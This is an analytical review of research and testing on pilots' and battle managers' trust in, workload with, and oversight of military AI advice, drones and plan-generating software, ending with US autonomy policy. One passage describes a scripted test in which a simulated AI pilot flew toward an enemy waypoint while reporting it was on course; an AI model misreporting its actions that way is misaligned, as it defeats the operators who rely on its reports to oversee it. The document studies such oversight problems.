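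Average trust was 3.82 in the missions with mostly good advice and 2.37 in those with mostly bad advice. Participants also complied with more recommendations and identified more tracks correctly when the advice was mostly good. Differences between the missions accounted for more than half of the variation in both compliance (partial η² = .58) and accuracy (partial η² = .54).

Lower compliance with bad advice is desirable, but the participants had unusual help. After each decision, they received a report on whether they had destroyed a real target or correctly dismissed a decoy, so after one or two reports they had direct evidence of whether the scores were worth following. A pilot in combat may never learn that a dismissed track was a real radar, or may learn it only when the radar guides a missile. During a run of wrong scores, an alert participant could even have started doing the opposite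 of what the tablet recommended, which would rarely work with a failing sensor.

Scielzo and Lin gave more weight to trust ratings that participants entered soon after a report. The averages of 3.82 and 2.37 are therefore weighted toward moments when participants had just learned whether they were right. Trust may have differed less during the long stretches between reports.

The results combine pilots and non-pilots, so they don't show how fighter pilots alone performed or responded. On a separate questionnaire, the pilots were more inclined than the non-pilots to trust technology in general (3.96 against 3.58 out of 5). They were also about 17 years older on average, so the difference may not come from flying.

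### Two descriptions of the same missions

Scielzo and Lin describe missions 3 and 4 differently in their text and in the table that sets out the design:

| Mission | Hostile boats | Advice according to the text | Advice according to the table | Group in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 3 wrong, then 2 right | 3 wrong, then 2 right | Bad |
| 2 | Yes | 5 right | 5 right | Good |
| 3 | No | 3 right, then 2 wrong | 5 wrong | Good |
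| 4 | No | 5 wrong | 2 right, then 3 wrong | Bad |

The discrepancy between the text and the table matters because the analysis combined missions 2 and 3 as the "good" system and missions 1 and 4 as the "bad" one. If the text is right, 8 of 10 recommendations were correct in the good group and 2 of 10 in the bad group. If the table is right, the figures are 5 of 10 and 4 of 10, and a trust gap of nearly one and a half points would be very hard to explain. The table would also imply that participants trusted a system that was wrong every time about as much as one that was always right. The text is therefore probably correct, but readers should not have to infer this from the results.

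### How long a first impression lasts

Scielzo and Lin concluded that accuracy at the start of a mission anchored trust for the rest of it. This conclusion depends on the text's version of the results. Trust in mission 3, where the advice was accurate at first and then became inaccurate, did not differ significantly from trust in the mission where it was always right. Trust in mission 1, where the advice started badly and improved, did not differ significantly from trust in the mission where it was always wrong.

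The early recommendations were also the majority in both mixed missions, which would affect the averages even without an anchor. Imagine participants with no memory, who report a trust of 4 after right advice and 2 after wrong advice:

| Advice | Average trust without an anchor |
|---|---|
| 5 right | 4.0 |
| 3 right, then 2 wrong | 3.2 |
| 3 wrong, then 2 right | 2.8 |
| 5 wrong | 2.0 |

These hypothetical participants would rate the two mixed missions similarly, but the actual participants rated them significantly differently, so earlier advice seems to have had a lasting effect. The evidence would be stronger if Scielzo and Lin had reported trust just before and just after the advice changed. Participants who ran out of time would also have seen fewer of the later recommendations.

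Lasting distrust may have been reasonable after three errors and one success. Continued trust in mission 3 was more dangerous, because it meant relying on a system that had begun to fail. A pilot would face the same problem if a drone's sensor were damaged halfway through a sortie.

The effect did not seem to carry over from one mission to the next. Scielzo and Lin suggest this was because the system was so unpredictable, and they expect stronger biases with a system that is consistently good or bad. A pilot who flies with the same drones every week may well begin each sortie with an opinion of them already formed.

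### Little evidence on workload

Scielzo and Lin expected high workload to harm performance but found a significant relationship in only one of the four missions, perhaps because the hostile boats did not make the job hard enough. In mission 1, participants with higher NASA-TLX scores complied with fewer recommendations (a correlation of −.51) and identified fewer tracks correctly (−.45). With two such tests in each of four missions, a few significant results could arise by chance. Participants may also have found the mission more demanding because they were doing badly.

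The link between trust and performance is also unclear. Participants' running trust ratings did not correlate significantly with compliance or accuracy, although Hartzler and colleagues had found more compliance when people reported high trust. Scores on a longer trust questionnaire after each mission correlated with both compliance (.48) and accuracy (.41). But good advice would raise trust, compliance and accuracy together, so these correlations do not show that trust improved performance. The analysis also counted several missions by the same person as separate data points.

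Body sensors added little. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wristbands, and the researchers had usable heart data only for the pilots. Heart rate differed significantly around the truth reports, but by only about 7% of its standard deviation. CAE developed the running trust measure and recommends it for future research, so independent replication would be valuable.

### Training crews to check targets

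Training could help crews judge the advice they receive. It will probably combine simulation with real flying. A speaker in TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* expects to use simulated drones, partly because real ones may be too far away for the pilot to see. The speaker says pilots also need some live flights with real drones.

In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (2026), Hurault, Jarry and colleagues at the French Air and Space Force's academy tested a much smaller intervention. Forty military aircrew, with an average age of about 24, took a 15-minute virtual-reality flight close to the ground. Every 90 seconds, a target proposal from a drone appeared in the cockpit, with an image and a statement about the target's position relative to another object. Participants had up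 to 10 seconds to decide whether the statement was correct. Half of the statements were wrong.

After the first flight, 18 of the participants spent 45 minutes at a computer judging 160 more proposals, with an explanation after each answer. The other 22 had no training. Everyone flew again 24 hours later.

| | Training group, before | Training group, after | Control group, before | Control group, after |
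|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 48% | 25% | 51% | 43% |
| Response time | 7.5 s | 6.0 s | 7.9 s | 7.1 s |
| Workload score | 14.0 | 12.5 | 14.4 | 13.2 |

The training group's error rate fell by 23 percentage points and the control group's by 8, so the training seems to account for about 15 points of the drop. This is a useful gain from less than an hour of practice, and it makes recommendations easier to check.

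Before training, however, the crews did no better than chance, since half of the statements were wrong and guessing would produce errors about 50% of the time. Even after training, they misjudged one proposal in four. As with the students in the IMPACT experiment, such checks could do more harm than good when the aid is reliable. If the drones were right 95% of the time, crews with this error rate would reject about 24 good proposals for every four bad ones they caught. Crews would need far more practice, or a clearer display, before their checks improved on the proposals of such reliable drones.

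Workload fell by about the same amount in both groups. Hurault and colleagues suggest that the ratings reflect the whole flight, not just the target task. The timing supports this explanation. Judging a proposal took about 8% of each 90-second interval before training and about 7% afterwards, so most of the flight was as demanding as before.

The test closely resembled the training, and nobody knows how long the benefit lasts beyond a day. Participants also had no reason to come to trust the drones, because a proposal was as likely to be wrong as right. The experiment trained them to check advice without training them to decide when it needs checking.

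### Training crews to expect mistakes

Trust calibration training tries to teach that second skill by telling people in advance what the machine does badly. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) tested it in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* with 30 teams operating a simulated drone that photographed ground targets. Two participants in each team worked as navigator and photographer, and believed the pilot was a computer program. The pilot was actually a researcher following a script, which let the experimenters control exactly when the "AI pilot" failed.

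Ten teams received each kind of training. The control teams learned the basic task. In calibration training, the instructions warned participants that the AI pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, and that they would need to be persistent with it. During a practice mission, the AI pilot was slow to respond, and a researcher prompted participants to resend their message. In coordination training, the AI pilot demonstrated good communication during practice by sending or requesting essential information after 20 seconds, compared with 60 seconds for the other teams.

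Each team then flew five 40-minute missions. The AI pilot sometimes failed to interpret messages or applied the wrong speed and altitude. At other times, equipment such as a display or a communications link failed.

After the last mission, teams with calibration training agreed more strongly with the statement "I trusted the pilot" than control teams (p = .002) or teams with coordination training (p = .049). An eight-question measure of trust in the AI pilot showed no significant effect. Teams with calibration training also performed no better than control teams.

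Coordination training did more for performance. Teams that received it were more likely than the control teams to overcome the AI pilot's failures (p = .024), and they photographed targets more efficiently (p = .007). Johnson and colleagues had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with the AI pilot's mistakes, so the result was partly a surprise. The advantage needs replication because each group had only ten teams and each team faced only three AI-pilot failures. It is plausible, though, because a team that shares information early has more time to notice and correct a misunderstanding.

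Johnson and colleagues interpret responses to the single trust question as a sign that realistic expectations protect trust when a machine fails. That may be true, and it is useful to anyone who fears that warning crews about a system's faults will make them reject it. But every group faced the same schedule of failures, so, as in the Army handoff experiment, a difference in trust does not show better calibration. The last failure before the final questionnaire was a simulated cyberattack in which the AI pilot flew towards an enemy waypoint while reporting that it was on course. A team that still trusted the AI pilot afterwards might have been well prepared for mistakes, or might have trusted it too much.

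## Air battle managers and machine-made plans: the DASH experiments

In the simulator experiment with thirteen fighter pilots, an air battle manager pointed out faulty drones over the headset. Real air battle managers have a much wider job. From radar aircraft or ground control centres, they monitor a large area of airspace, decide what needs attention and assign aircraft to deal with it. A battle manager's mistake can send a whole formation out with the wrong weapons, while a pilot who accepts bad advice may misdirect one drone.

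Even a single strike requires several linked choices. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), battle manager Capt. Steven Mohan described needing one weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link. Battle managers also consider the weather, the risk to civilians and which friendly forces are available. The result is a course of action, a candidate plan that assigns forces, timing and routes to a military task.

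Many countries and defence companies are building software to generate these plans, according to *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026). The US Air Force tests such software in two-week events in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

### The three sprints of 2025

The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions, and each DASH sprint in 2025 covered one of them. Companies sent teams of programmers, and the 805th Combat Training Squadron, which hosts the sprints, entered its own team.

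| Sprint | Decision | Software teams | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | What the crew can and should do about something it has found, from attack to rescue | 5 | Decisions seven times faster, with three times as many valid solutions |
| July | Which weapon system to use against a target | 7 | Recommendations in under ten seconds, with 30 times as many options |
| September | What else the plan needs, such as refuelling, routes and timing | 7 | Plans in under a minute; 97% viable from the best system, 48% from people |

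*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how the April sprint compared crews with and without new software. Battle managers first worked through a simulated battle with their usual tools, and later faced similar but not identical scenarios with the software. By then, the programmers had watched the crews at work and adjusted the software based on the crews' feedback.

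The crews worked without the software first, so they had more practice by the time they used it. Practice probably can't explain a sevenfold gain in speed, but it could explain a modest improvement in quality. Most of the published figures come from press releases and interviews, which don't give the number of crews or how much their results varied.

It is also unclear how independent the judges were. The 805th ran the events and entered a team, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* reports that it also analyses the results. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) does not identify who decided whether plans in the September sprint were viable, or what the criteria were. The comparison would be more convincing if the judges had not known which plans came from software.

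### Faster plans, and more bad ones

In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that led the sprints, said the software took about eight seconds in July to produce ten courses of action, while the operators took about 16 minutes to produce three. By his figures, the software was about 120 times as fast and produced about three times as many plans. Col. John Ohlund, the team's director, told DefenseScoop that it was 16 times as fast and produced 30 times as many solutions. An airman told the same outlet that the process had taken about ten minutes without AI.

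These figures may describe different tasks or stages of the work. For example, the sixteenfold gain could include the time a person spent choosing a plan, though Ohlund described it as the speed of the machines' recommendations. The software was clearly much faster, but how much faster is unclear from these figures.

Claude also said that some of the software's plans were not completely viable, such as choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor when clouds could block its view of the target. He blamed such mistakes partly on the lack of time to build in checks. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, then the 805th's commander, told DefenseScoop that some wrong answers arose because the Air Force had not supplied weather data, which a person would have considered without prompting.

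Overall, the software was about as accurate as people, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). This is impressive for two weeks of programming, but a tool that is only as accurate as people and makes 30 times as many plans also makes 30 times as many bad ones. In one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. At least two thirds of that tool's errors therefore seem to have had a common cause, which makes them easier to fix but also means many plans on a list can share the same flaw.

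### What 97% and 48% leave out

The September result may overstate software's advantage because it compares the best of seven systems with typical human performance. The average system may have done much worse. Picking the top scorer afterwards also favours a system that happened to get easy problems.

The human score is surprisingly low for trained battle managers. The task may have been unfamiliar, or the standard may have been strict about things that computers calculate well, such as fuel and timing. These matter, since a bomber without enough fuel cannot complete its mission, but a standard that covered them and omitted the weather would favour software over people.

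The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added it by hand, such as by announcing that an airfield had closed. Adding weather this way can test whether a crew adapts its plan, but not whether software has stopped choosing infrared weapons for cloudy targets. Officials disagreed about how much weather mattered in the sprint. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* describes it as a key focus and reports that Finney called it important to include, while Ohlund told Henley that it was not a primary focus.

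Ohlund also said that the team observed no hallucinations. Henley defines these as incorrect or irrelevant outputs, which might include some of the best system's non-viable plans, so the organisers probably meant something narrower, such as an invented aircraft. If they checked only 300 outputs, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 60 hallucinations an hour at 6,000 plans an hour.

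Neither percentage measures how well people and software did together. Crews could improve on the software's 97% by catching its bad plans, or do worse by mistakenly changing good ones. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing, predicted in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that teams of people and machines would outperform either one alone. She may be right, but testing this requires separate scores for people, for software and for the plans people chose with the software's help. The published results also don't include how often operators caught bad plans or how long checking took.

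### Reviewing 6,000 plans an hour

In the July sprint, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, or one every 0.6 seconds. No one could read them that fast, but the software ranked them, so a reviewer could start with the highest-ranked ones.

The table below shows how long different ways of reviewing the plans would take, assuming that 70% are viable, that each check takes a minute and is always correct, and that bad plans are scattered randomly through the list.

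| What the reviewer does | Plans checked | Time | Bad plans chosen for the 20 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every plan | 6,000 | 100 hours | 0 |
| Compares the top five for each problem | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0 |
| Works down each list to the first good plan | About 29 | 29 minutes | 0 |
| Takes the top plan without checking | 0 | None | 6 |

With 97% of plans viable, finding the first good plan for every problem would take about 21 minutes, and taking the top plan unchecked would produce a bad choice less than once in 20 problems on average. A reviewer can therefore manage a large number of plans by ignoring nearly all of them, but then most of the extra plans add little. Comparing even five options for each problem would take more than the hour.

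A long list does have one advantage, because wrongly rejecting a good plan does little harm when another is waiting. Suppose a more realistic reviewer catches 80% of bad plans but also rejects 10% of good ones. If the tool is right 70% of the time, about 9% of the approved plans are bad. If it is right 97% of the time, only about 0.7% are. These rates are invented, and the sprints most need to measure the real ones.

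The calculation also assumes that the errors are unrelated. If software doesn't account for clouds, the first dozen plans might all use the same infrared weapon, carried by different aircraft on different routes. Reviewers will accept the first plan unless they think of the weather, in which case they have to reject all of them. Grouping plans by the weapons and assumptions they share would help reviewers more than giving them a longer list.

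The official call for the September sprint, reposted by BidNet Direct, predicted that there would be more courses of action than people could analyse by hand. It suggested displaying them as a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join several items, such as a bomber, its tanker and the aircraft protecting it. This could show the structure of many plans at once, but it might not reveal an assumption they all share, such as clear weather.

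Some plans are also hard to check because they fall outside the reviewer's training. The July scenario included Army air defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the software could suggest options people would not otherwise have considered, but also reported lacking the training to make full use of other services' systems. Battle managers may therefore be least able to check the software's most useful suggestions.

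### From making plans to judging them

Ohlund said the sprints aimed to shift cognitive load from people to computers. In SIGNAL Media, Ohlund distinguished a human "in the loop", who helps build the decision, from a human "on the loop", who makes the final choices after the computer makes all the recommendations and puts them in order.

This change removes a lot of tedious work, but planners also learn how a plan fits together by building it. A battle manager who has spent 19 minutes finding a tanker for a bomber knows what will happen if the tanker is late. Someone who receives the finished plan has to work this out or act without knowing it. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) predicts that AI will let fewer people run a command post but make their work with machines much more complex. It lists validating recommendations and maintaining situation awareness among the tasks that will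 have to change.

Omission errors also remain a risk, for example when the best option is to wait or to use a satellite the software has no data on. The call for the September sprint included the question of how many decision opportunities the crew and software would miss. This would have been a useful measure of such errors, but the published results do not include it.

### The 2026 sprints

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three decisions from the earlier sprints in an event called MASH, the first to include Space Force personnel as operators. One tool identified possible actions, another matched them with weapons, and a third built complete plans. The Turkish newspaper Ekonomim reported in *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek?* that about 100 people took part.

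Different companies' tools exchanged data through government-owned software, which lets the Air Force replace one tool without replacing the others. But errors can accumulate as one tool's output feeds the next. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time, with independent errors, all three would be right only 73% of the time. A reviewer who sees only the final plan might find a fuel error but miss the first tool's error about the target.

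In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, told Henley that a team that had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking could complete five or six with the software. That is a large gain, even if a week of practice explains some of it, but the crew may have had just as much to do. In an invented example, a crew working by hand spends 50 minutes building a plan and 5 minutes checking it. With software, it completes six taskings, spending 1 minute setting up each one and 8 minutes checking it. The crew works for about as long as before, but it now spends 48 of its 54 minutes checking and is responsible for six decisions instead of one.

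Whether workload falls therefore depends partly on what commanders do with the time saved. If they assign more taskings until the crew is busy again, the software increases output but does not reduce workload. It would help to measure workload both with a fixed number of taskings and with the crew taking on as many as it can.

In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the MASH data was still under way, but early trends again showed faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026)). Another sprint that month included scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed during the mission. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory measured each run and gave crews and programmers the results immediately. Frost said afterwards that a well-designed team of people and machines can "free up an operator's cognitive resources" (quoted by Henley in *DAF accelerates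 joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*).

The 711th collected workload data in the July 2025 sprint, and a photograph published with the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* shows specialists analysing more workload data on 22 July 2026. But the public accounts give no workload scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software reduced the crews' workload, or by how much.

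### Was the rising trust calibrated?

Henley reports that operators began the September sprint sceptical and came to trust the software as they used it. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of its plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. This is encouraging because Nguyen noticed that the plans were imperfect and treated them as drafts. But the value of such a draft depends on what is wrong with the other 20%. It is easy to use if it only needs a better route, but could be worse than no draft if it overlooks an enemy air defence battery.

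Operators had good reason to trust the software more if it was improving, as it should have been because programmers were fixing it throughout the event. They may also have trusted it more because it was fast and easy to use, though neither quality makes a plan good. DefenseScoop reported that during the July sprint, the software often gave reasons for its rankings, and that these reasons increased battle managers' confidence. The reasons could have helped them spot errors or made poor rankings seem justified.

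The organisers of the September sprint could check whether operators were more confident in the 97% system than in the weakest one, and in good plans than in bad ones from the same system. The event included seven teams' systems, presumably of different quality, and the organisers rotated operators through the experiment. The official call also included the question of how confident operators were in the solutions.

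Frost told Dayton Daily News that operators at the sprints said they would love to have the tools "tomorrow", although the tools were "not perfect". Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. But comfort alone is not enough, since the Patriot crews of 2003 had doctrine and training that encouraged trust.

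### Software that judges the plans

If people cannot review thousands of plans, software could do some of the reviewing. In *Improving battle planning through AI*, DARPA seeks tools that evaluate courses of action automatically, with speed and accuracy among the main measures of success. In answers to companies' questions, DARPA (2025) said it intended the tools for wargames and would measure their accuracy against the data or simulations used to build them.

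Such a tool could quickly remove plans that run out of fuel or send two aircraft to the same tanker at once. Battle managers could then spend their time on questions that are harder to compute, such as whether a plan fits the commander's intent. But matching the original simulation does not show that the simulation was right. If the simulation left out clouds, a tool could match it perfectly and still approve infrared weapons for a target hidden by cloud.

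## Flight tests and rules for commanding autonomous wingmen

A fighter pilot with collaborative combat aircraft in the formation may have only seconds to judge what a drone is doing, whereas battle managers at the DASH sprints could take minutes to examine a plan. The US Air Force has now ordered these drones into production, but it hasn't made clear how many one pilot should command.

### Where the programme stands

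In June 2026, the Air Force awarded production contracts for two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury. It expects to buy more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). It is buying the software separately. Six companies can compete to supply it, and the Air Force plans to choose one main supplier by summer 2027, although it may license software from any of the six. A government-owned architecture lets it move the software between aircraft types.

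This arrangement complicates trust, because what a pilot learns about a drone is mostly how its software behaves. A pilot might learn over fifty sorties that an FQ-44A tends to turn early near a boundary, then find that the same aircraft turns late after it switches to another software supplier. To judge each drone on its own record, the pilot would need to know which program and version it was running.

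Pilots have begun commanding drones from the air. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot over Nevada used a cockpit tablet to direct an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone that stands in for a CCA, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. In a second test, an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 to adjust its waypoints, fly patrols and carry out simulated engagements (The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026)). In June 2026, Singsit's *Autonodyne’s Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* reported a similar demonstration with an F-35. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave broad orders to a YFQ-44A, the prototype of the Fury, and the drone's software determined how to carry them out (ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*).

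The announcements describe what the drones did but not how busy the pilots were. In October 2026, the pilot commanded only one drone, while proposals have ranged from three to eight per fighter. The simulator experiments with four drones are still the closest evidence on workload at those ratios, and their results were inconclusive.

The interface is also unsettled. SlashGear reports that a General Atomics vice president admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is very hard. It also reports that the second F-22 test replaced the tablet with an interface called Bashi, but Singsit calls Bashi a tablet. The improvement may therefore be in the software and its links to the aircraft, and pilots may still have to look down at a touchscreen in a hard turn.

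The YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target in July 2026, and the YFQ-42A did so in November, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026). Before the July shot, testers checked in simulation that the aircraft executed operators' commands precisely (U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*). This check is essential, but it can't test whether a pilot directing several drones would give the right command.

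Operational units are starting to work on that problem. In July, the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit flew YFQ-44As alongside crewed aircraft from Creech Air Force Base, and operational testers collected data (Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026)). General Atomics' drones stopped flying for a time in 2026 after one of them crashed (45eNord.ca's *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44* (2026)).

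Controllers on the ground may also command CCAs. In August, the Air Force tried out portable ground command posts for them, according to Air Force Materiel Command. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center* argues that the mission should determine whether a pilot or a command centre controls the drones. A controller on the ground has more attention to spare than a pilot, but an enemy may jam the link to the drones.

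### Drowning in data

On 1 December 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference on training and simulation that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that Cropsey also described operators in general as already overwhelmed. Cropsey compared the interface pilots need to a phone, which is extremely complex inside but simple to use. Cropsey said the system isn't ready if decisions about where to point and what to shoot aren't largely intuitive in combat.

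The warning has some credibility because it comes from the office that buys the drones. But Trevithick's report includes no measurements, so it doesn't show how many drones or how much data it takes to cause the problem.

The phone is also an awkward model for a weapon. A phone can hide its workings because its owner seldom needs to check them, and a bad route from a map app wastes ten minutes. A cockpit display could reduce the data from four drones to one red symbol, but that symbol could be wrong, as it was for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. In the IMPACT experiments, participants caught more bad plans when they had more information about them. A good display would therefore omit most of the data but keep the few facts that could change the pilot's mind, such as a missing IFF reply or a disagreement between two drones' sensors.

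Drones could give pilots more time to think. The Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* argues that drones flying ahead would draw missile fire that a pilot would otherwise have to dodge. A pilot who isn't dodging can review the sensor data and check for civilians before attacking.

Whether drones save the pilot time depends on how much attention each one takes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the minute before an attack a pilot without drones spends 30 seconds evading missiles and 20 seconds flying and using the radio, which leaves 10 seconds to check the target. If drones draw the fire and cut evasion to 5 seconds, they free 25 seconds. The pilot then gains time only if each drone takes less than about 6 seconds of attention with four drones, or about 3 seconds with eight. A flight test could measure the real times.

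### The wrong turn

Maj. Greg Search, who now works at Air Combat Command headquarters, was the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, the YFQ-42A. His War on the Rocks essay *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026) describes the first live flight of the programme's shared autonomy software on one of these aircraft. The software, which Search calls an agent, had to hold an altitude and an airspeed and determine which way to turn to stay inside a defined area on a map.

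During a task that a person or an ordinary autopilot could handle easily, the agent made what Search calls an inappropriate turn. Search then commanded a heading the team had planned beforehand, to lower the risk of an unexpected turn and a mid-air collision. An expert on the software was on call throughout the test, but pilots in combat won't have one.

Search worries most that pilots will learn from such episodes to override anything unfamiliar. Aircrew have always treated unexpected behavior by the aircraft as a malfunction. When a conventional drone loses contact with its operator, it follows a fixed list of actions that the operator already knows. An agent may instead find a good solution that nobody anticipated. A stressed pilot who overrode it would reject good solutions along with bad ones, and Search argues that the Air Force might then as well buy remote-controlled drones or missiles.

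Search proposes an "agent manual" that would apply to any aircraft running the same kind of software. Its ratings would depend on how hard a task is for the machine, which can differ greatly from how hard it is for a person. For example, if a patrol area lost one corner, a human pilot would barely notice, but an agent might stop following the boundary and cut across the area to cover more ground. Similarly, an agent trained for close air support in a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to close air support in an area of another shape.

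The manual would express the risk as a probability. Simulators could map how reliable the agent is at each task, and operators would compare the day's conditions with those the agent trained in. Search warns that sensor data may be worse in combat than in the simulator, and that even an agent with vast, perfect training can fail because of a bug in the latest update.

### The pilot's spare attention

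The proposal also treats the operator's available attention as one factor in how hard a task is for the agent. Search writes that someone landing a drone with a joystick can handle one, while someone managing patrols in fixed areas might handle hundreds. A pilot racing to intercept an enemy fighter might be able to give one order every five minutes.

Taken literally, that last figure implies long gaps between orders at the proposed ratios. If the pilot orders each drone in turn, each drone gets a new order every 15 minutes in a group of three and every 40 minutes in a group of eight. A drone patrolling empty airspace might cope with that, but a drone escorting the fighter into combat probably could not. Under Search's manual, the escort task would therefore count as harder with eight drones than with three, although the software and the aircraft are the same. A single order to the whole group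 would help only when every drone needs the same change.

A limit based on the pilot's spare attention is more useful than a single limit on drones per pilot, because the same pilot may be idle on the way to the fight and overloaded during it. But the body sensors in the OFFSET and fighter experiments were too unreliable to estimate spare attention in combat. A simpler method would be to set a limit for each phase of a mission in advance, such as one order a minute in cruise and one every five minutes during an intercept, and check those limits in simulators.

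The essay argues from experience, describing one flight in detail but reporting no trial of the manual. Nobody has tested whether pilots who knew an agent's failure probabilities would intervene at better moments. Shaw's drone experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would, because students who knew each drone's accuracy had better-calibrated trust but performed no better.

### Should a wingman surprise its pilot?

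Brown et al. describe an Air Force divided over how much autonomy its combat aircraft should have. *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming* (2022), by Heather Penney, a fellow at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, predates the flight tests but makes a strong case for predictable wingmen. Penney wants drones to behave as human warfighters expect and need. She wants them to share the pilot's tactical priorities and defer to the pilot, as a human wingman defers to a formation leader. She warns that pilots will have no use for drones that distract them enough to put the mission at risk.

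Predictable drones take less of a pilot's attention. A pilot who knows what a drone should be doing can check it at a glance, but has to work out the reason for an unexpected move. If each of four drones does something surprising every five minutes, and the pilot needs 15 seconds to understand each case, this takes a fifth of the pilot's time, even if every surprising move turns out to be a good one. With eight drones, it takes two fifths.

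A pilot who has no time to investigate must either override the drone or let it continue. Let p be the chance that a surprising action is a mistake, M the harm if a mistake goes ahead, and G the loss from overriding a good action. Overriding is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × G, or p > G ÷ (G + M).

If a mistake would be about as bad as the lost opportunity, the pilot should override only when a mistake is more likely than not. If the mistake could cause a collision 99 times as bad as losing a clever manoeuvre, the pilot should override whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 1%. The intervention in Search fits this rule. The pilot should accept a higher chance of a mistake from a drone alone over the sea than from one beside a crewed jet, even when the task is equally hard for the software. The manual would therefore have to rate the consequences of a failure as well as its probability.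 Search allows for this, because it calls for categories that follow the risks agents create.

Penney and Search differ most on whether human formations are a good model for drones. Penney recommends basing the drones' teamwork on proven human teams. Pilots would find that familiar, and test pilots trusted automatic ground collision avoidance partly because it flew the pull-up they had learned themselves. Familiar behavior can also mislead. A leader can safely assume that a human wingman who flies complex attacks can stay inside a box on a map, but the agent on Search's flight shows why nobody should assume this of a machine, however well it flies in formation.

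Penney also wants pilots to be able to adjust their control when the situation is confusing and their workload is high. This is sensible, but tightening control takes attention when the pilot has the least to spare. It would work best as a single command whose result the pilot already knows, like Search's pre-planned heading.

One compromise is to set fixed limits and leave the agent free within them. It could choose its own route and timing but could never come within a set distance of a crewed aircraft, leave its area or fire without permission. The pilot would only need to check that the drone was within its limits. A permitted manoeuvre could still cause trouble, for example by revealing the formation's position, but preventing the worst surprises would no longer depend on a busy pilot noticing them in time.

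### US rules on autonomy

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in November 2012 and last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It calls for training, realistic testing, and interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on what the system is doing and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Commanders and operators must use the weapons with "appropriate care" (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

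The directive sets no limit on workload. A pilot with eight drones has the same duty of care as a pilot with one, and the directive doesn't specify how much attention that duty requires. It deals with trust indirectly, by calling for enough testing to give people confidence that a weapon will function as anticipated. That wording favours Penney's side of the argument, since an agent that improvises will sometimes do what nobody anticipated. This is less of a problem if testers anticipate the range of an agent's behaviour instead of each action.

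The directive also defines an autonomous weapon by whether it can select and engage targets without further intervention. According to Search, agents could one day control a CCA from engine start to landing, except for choosing targets and using weapons. Such an aircraft could fly itself and still not count as an autonomous weapon, even though a wrong turn could kill a friendly pilot.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September, and notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. As of early December, there was no public confirmation of a new version. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told Breaking Defense that three months was enough for modest changes but not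 for a sweeping overhaul. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends modest changes with tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

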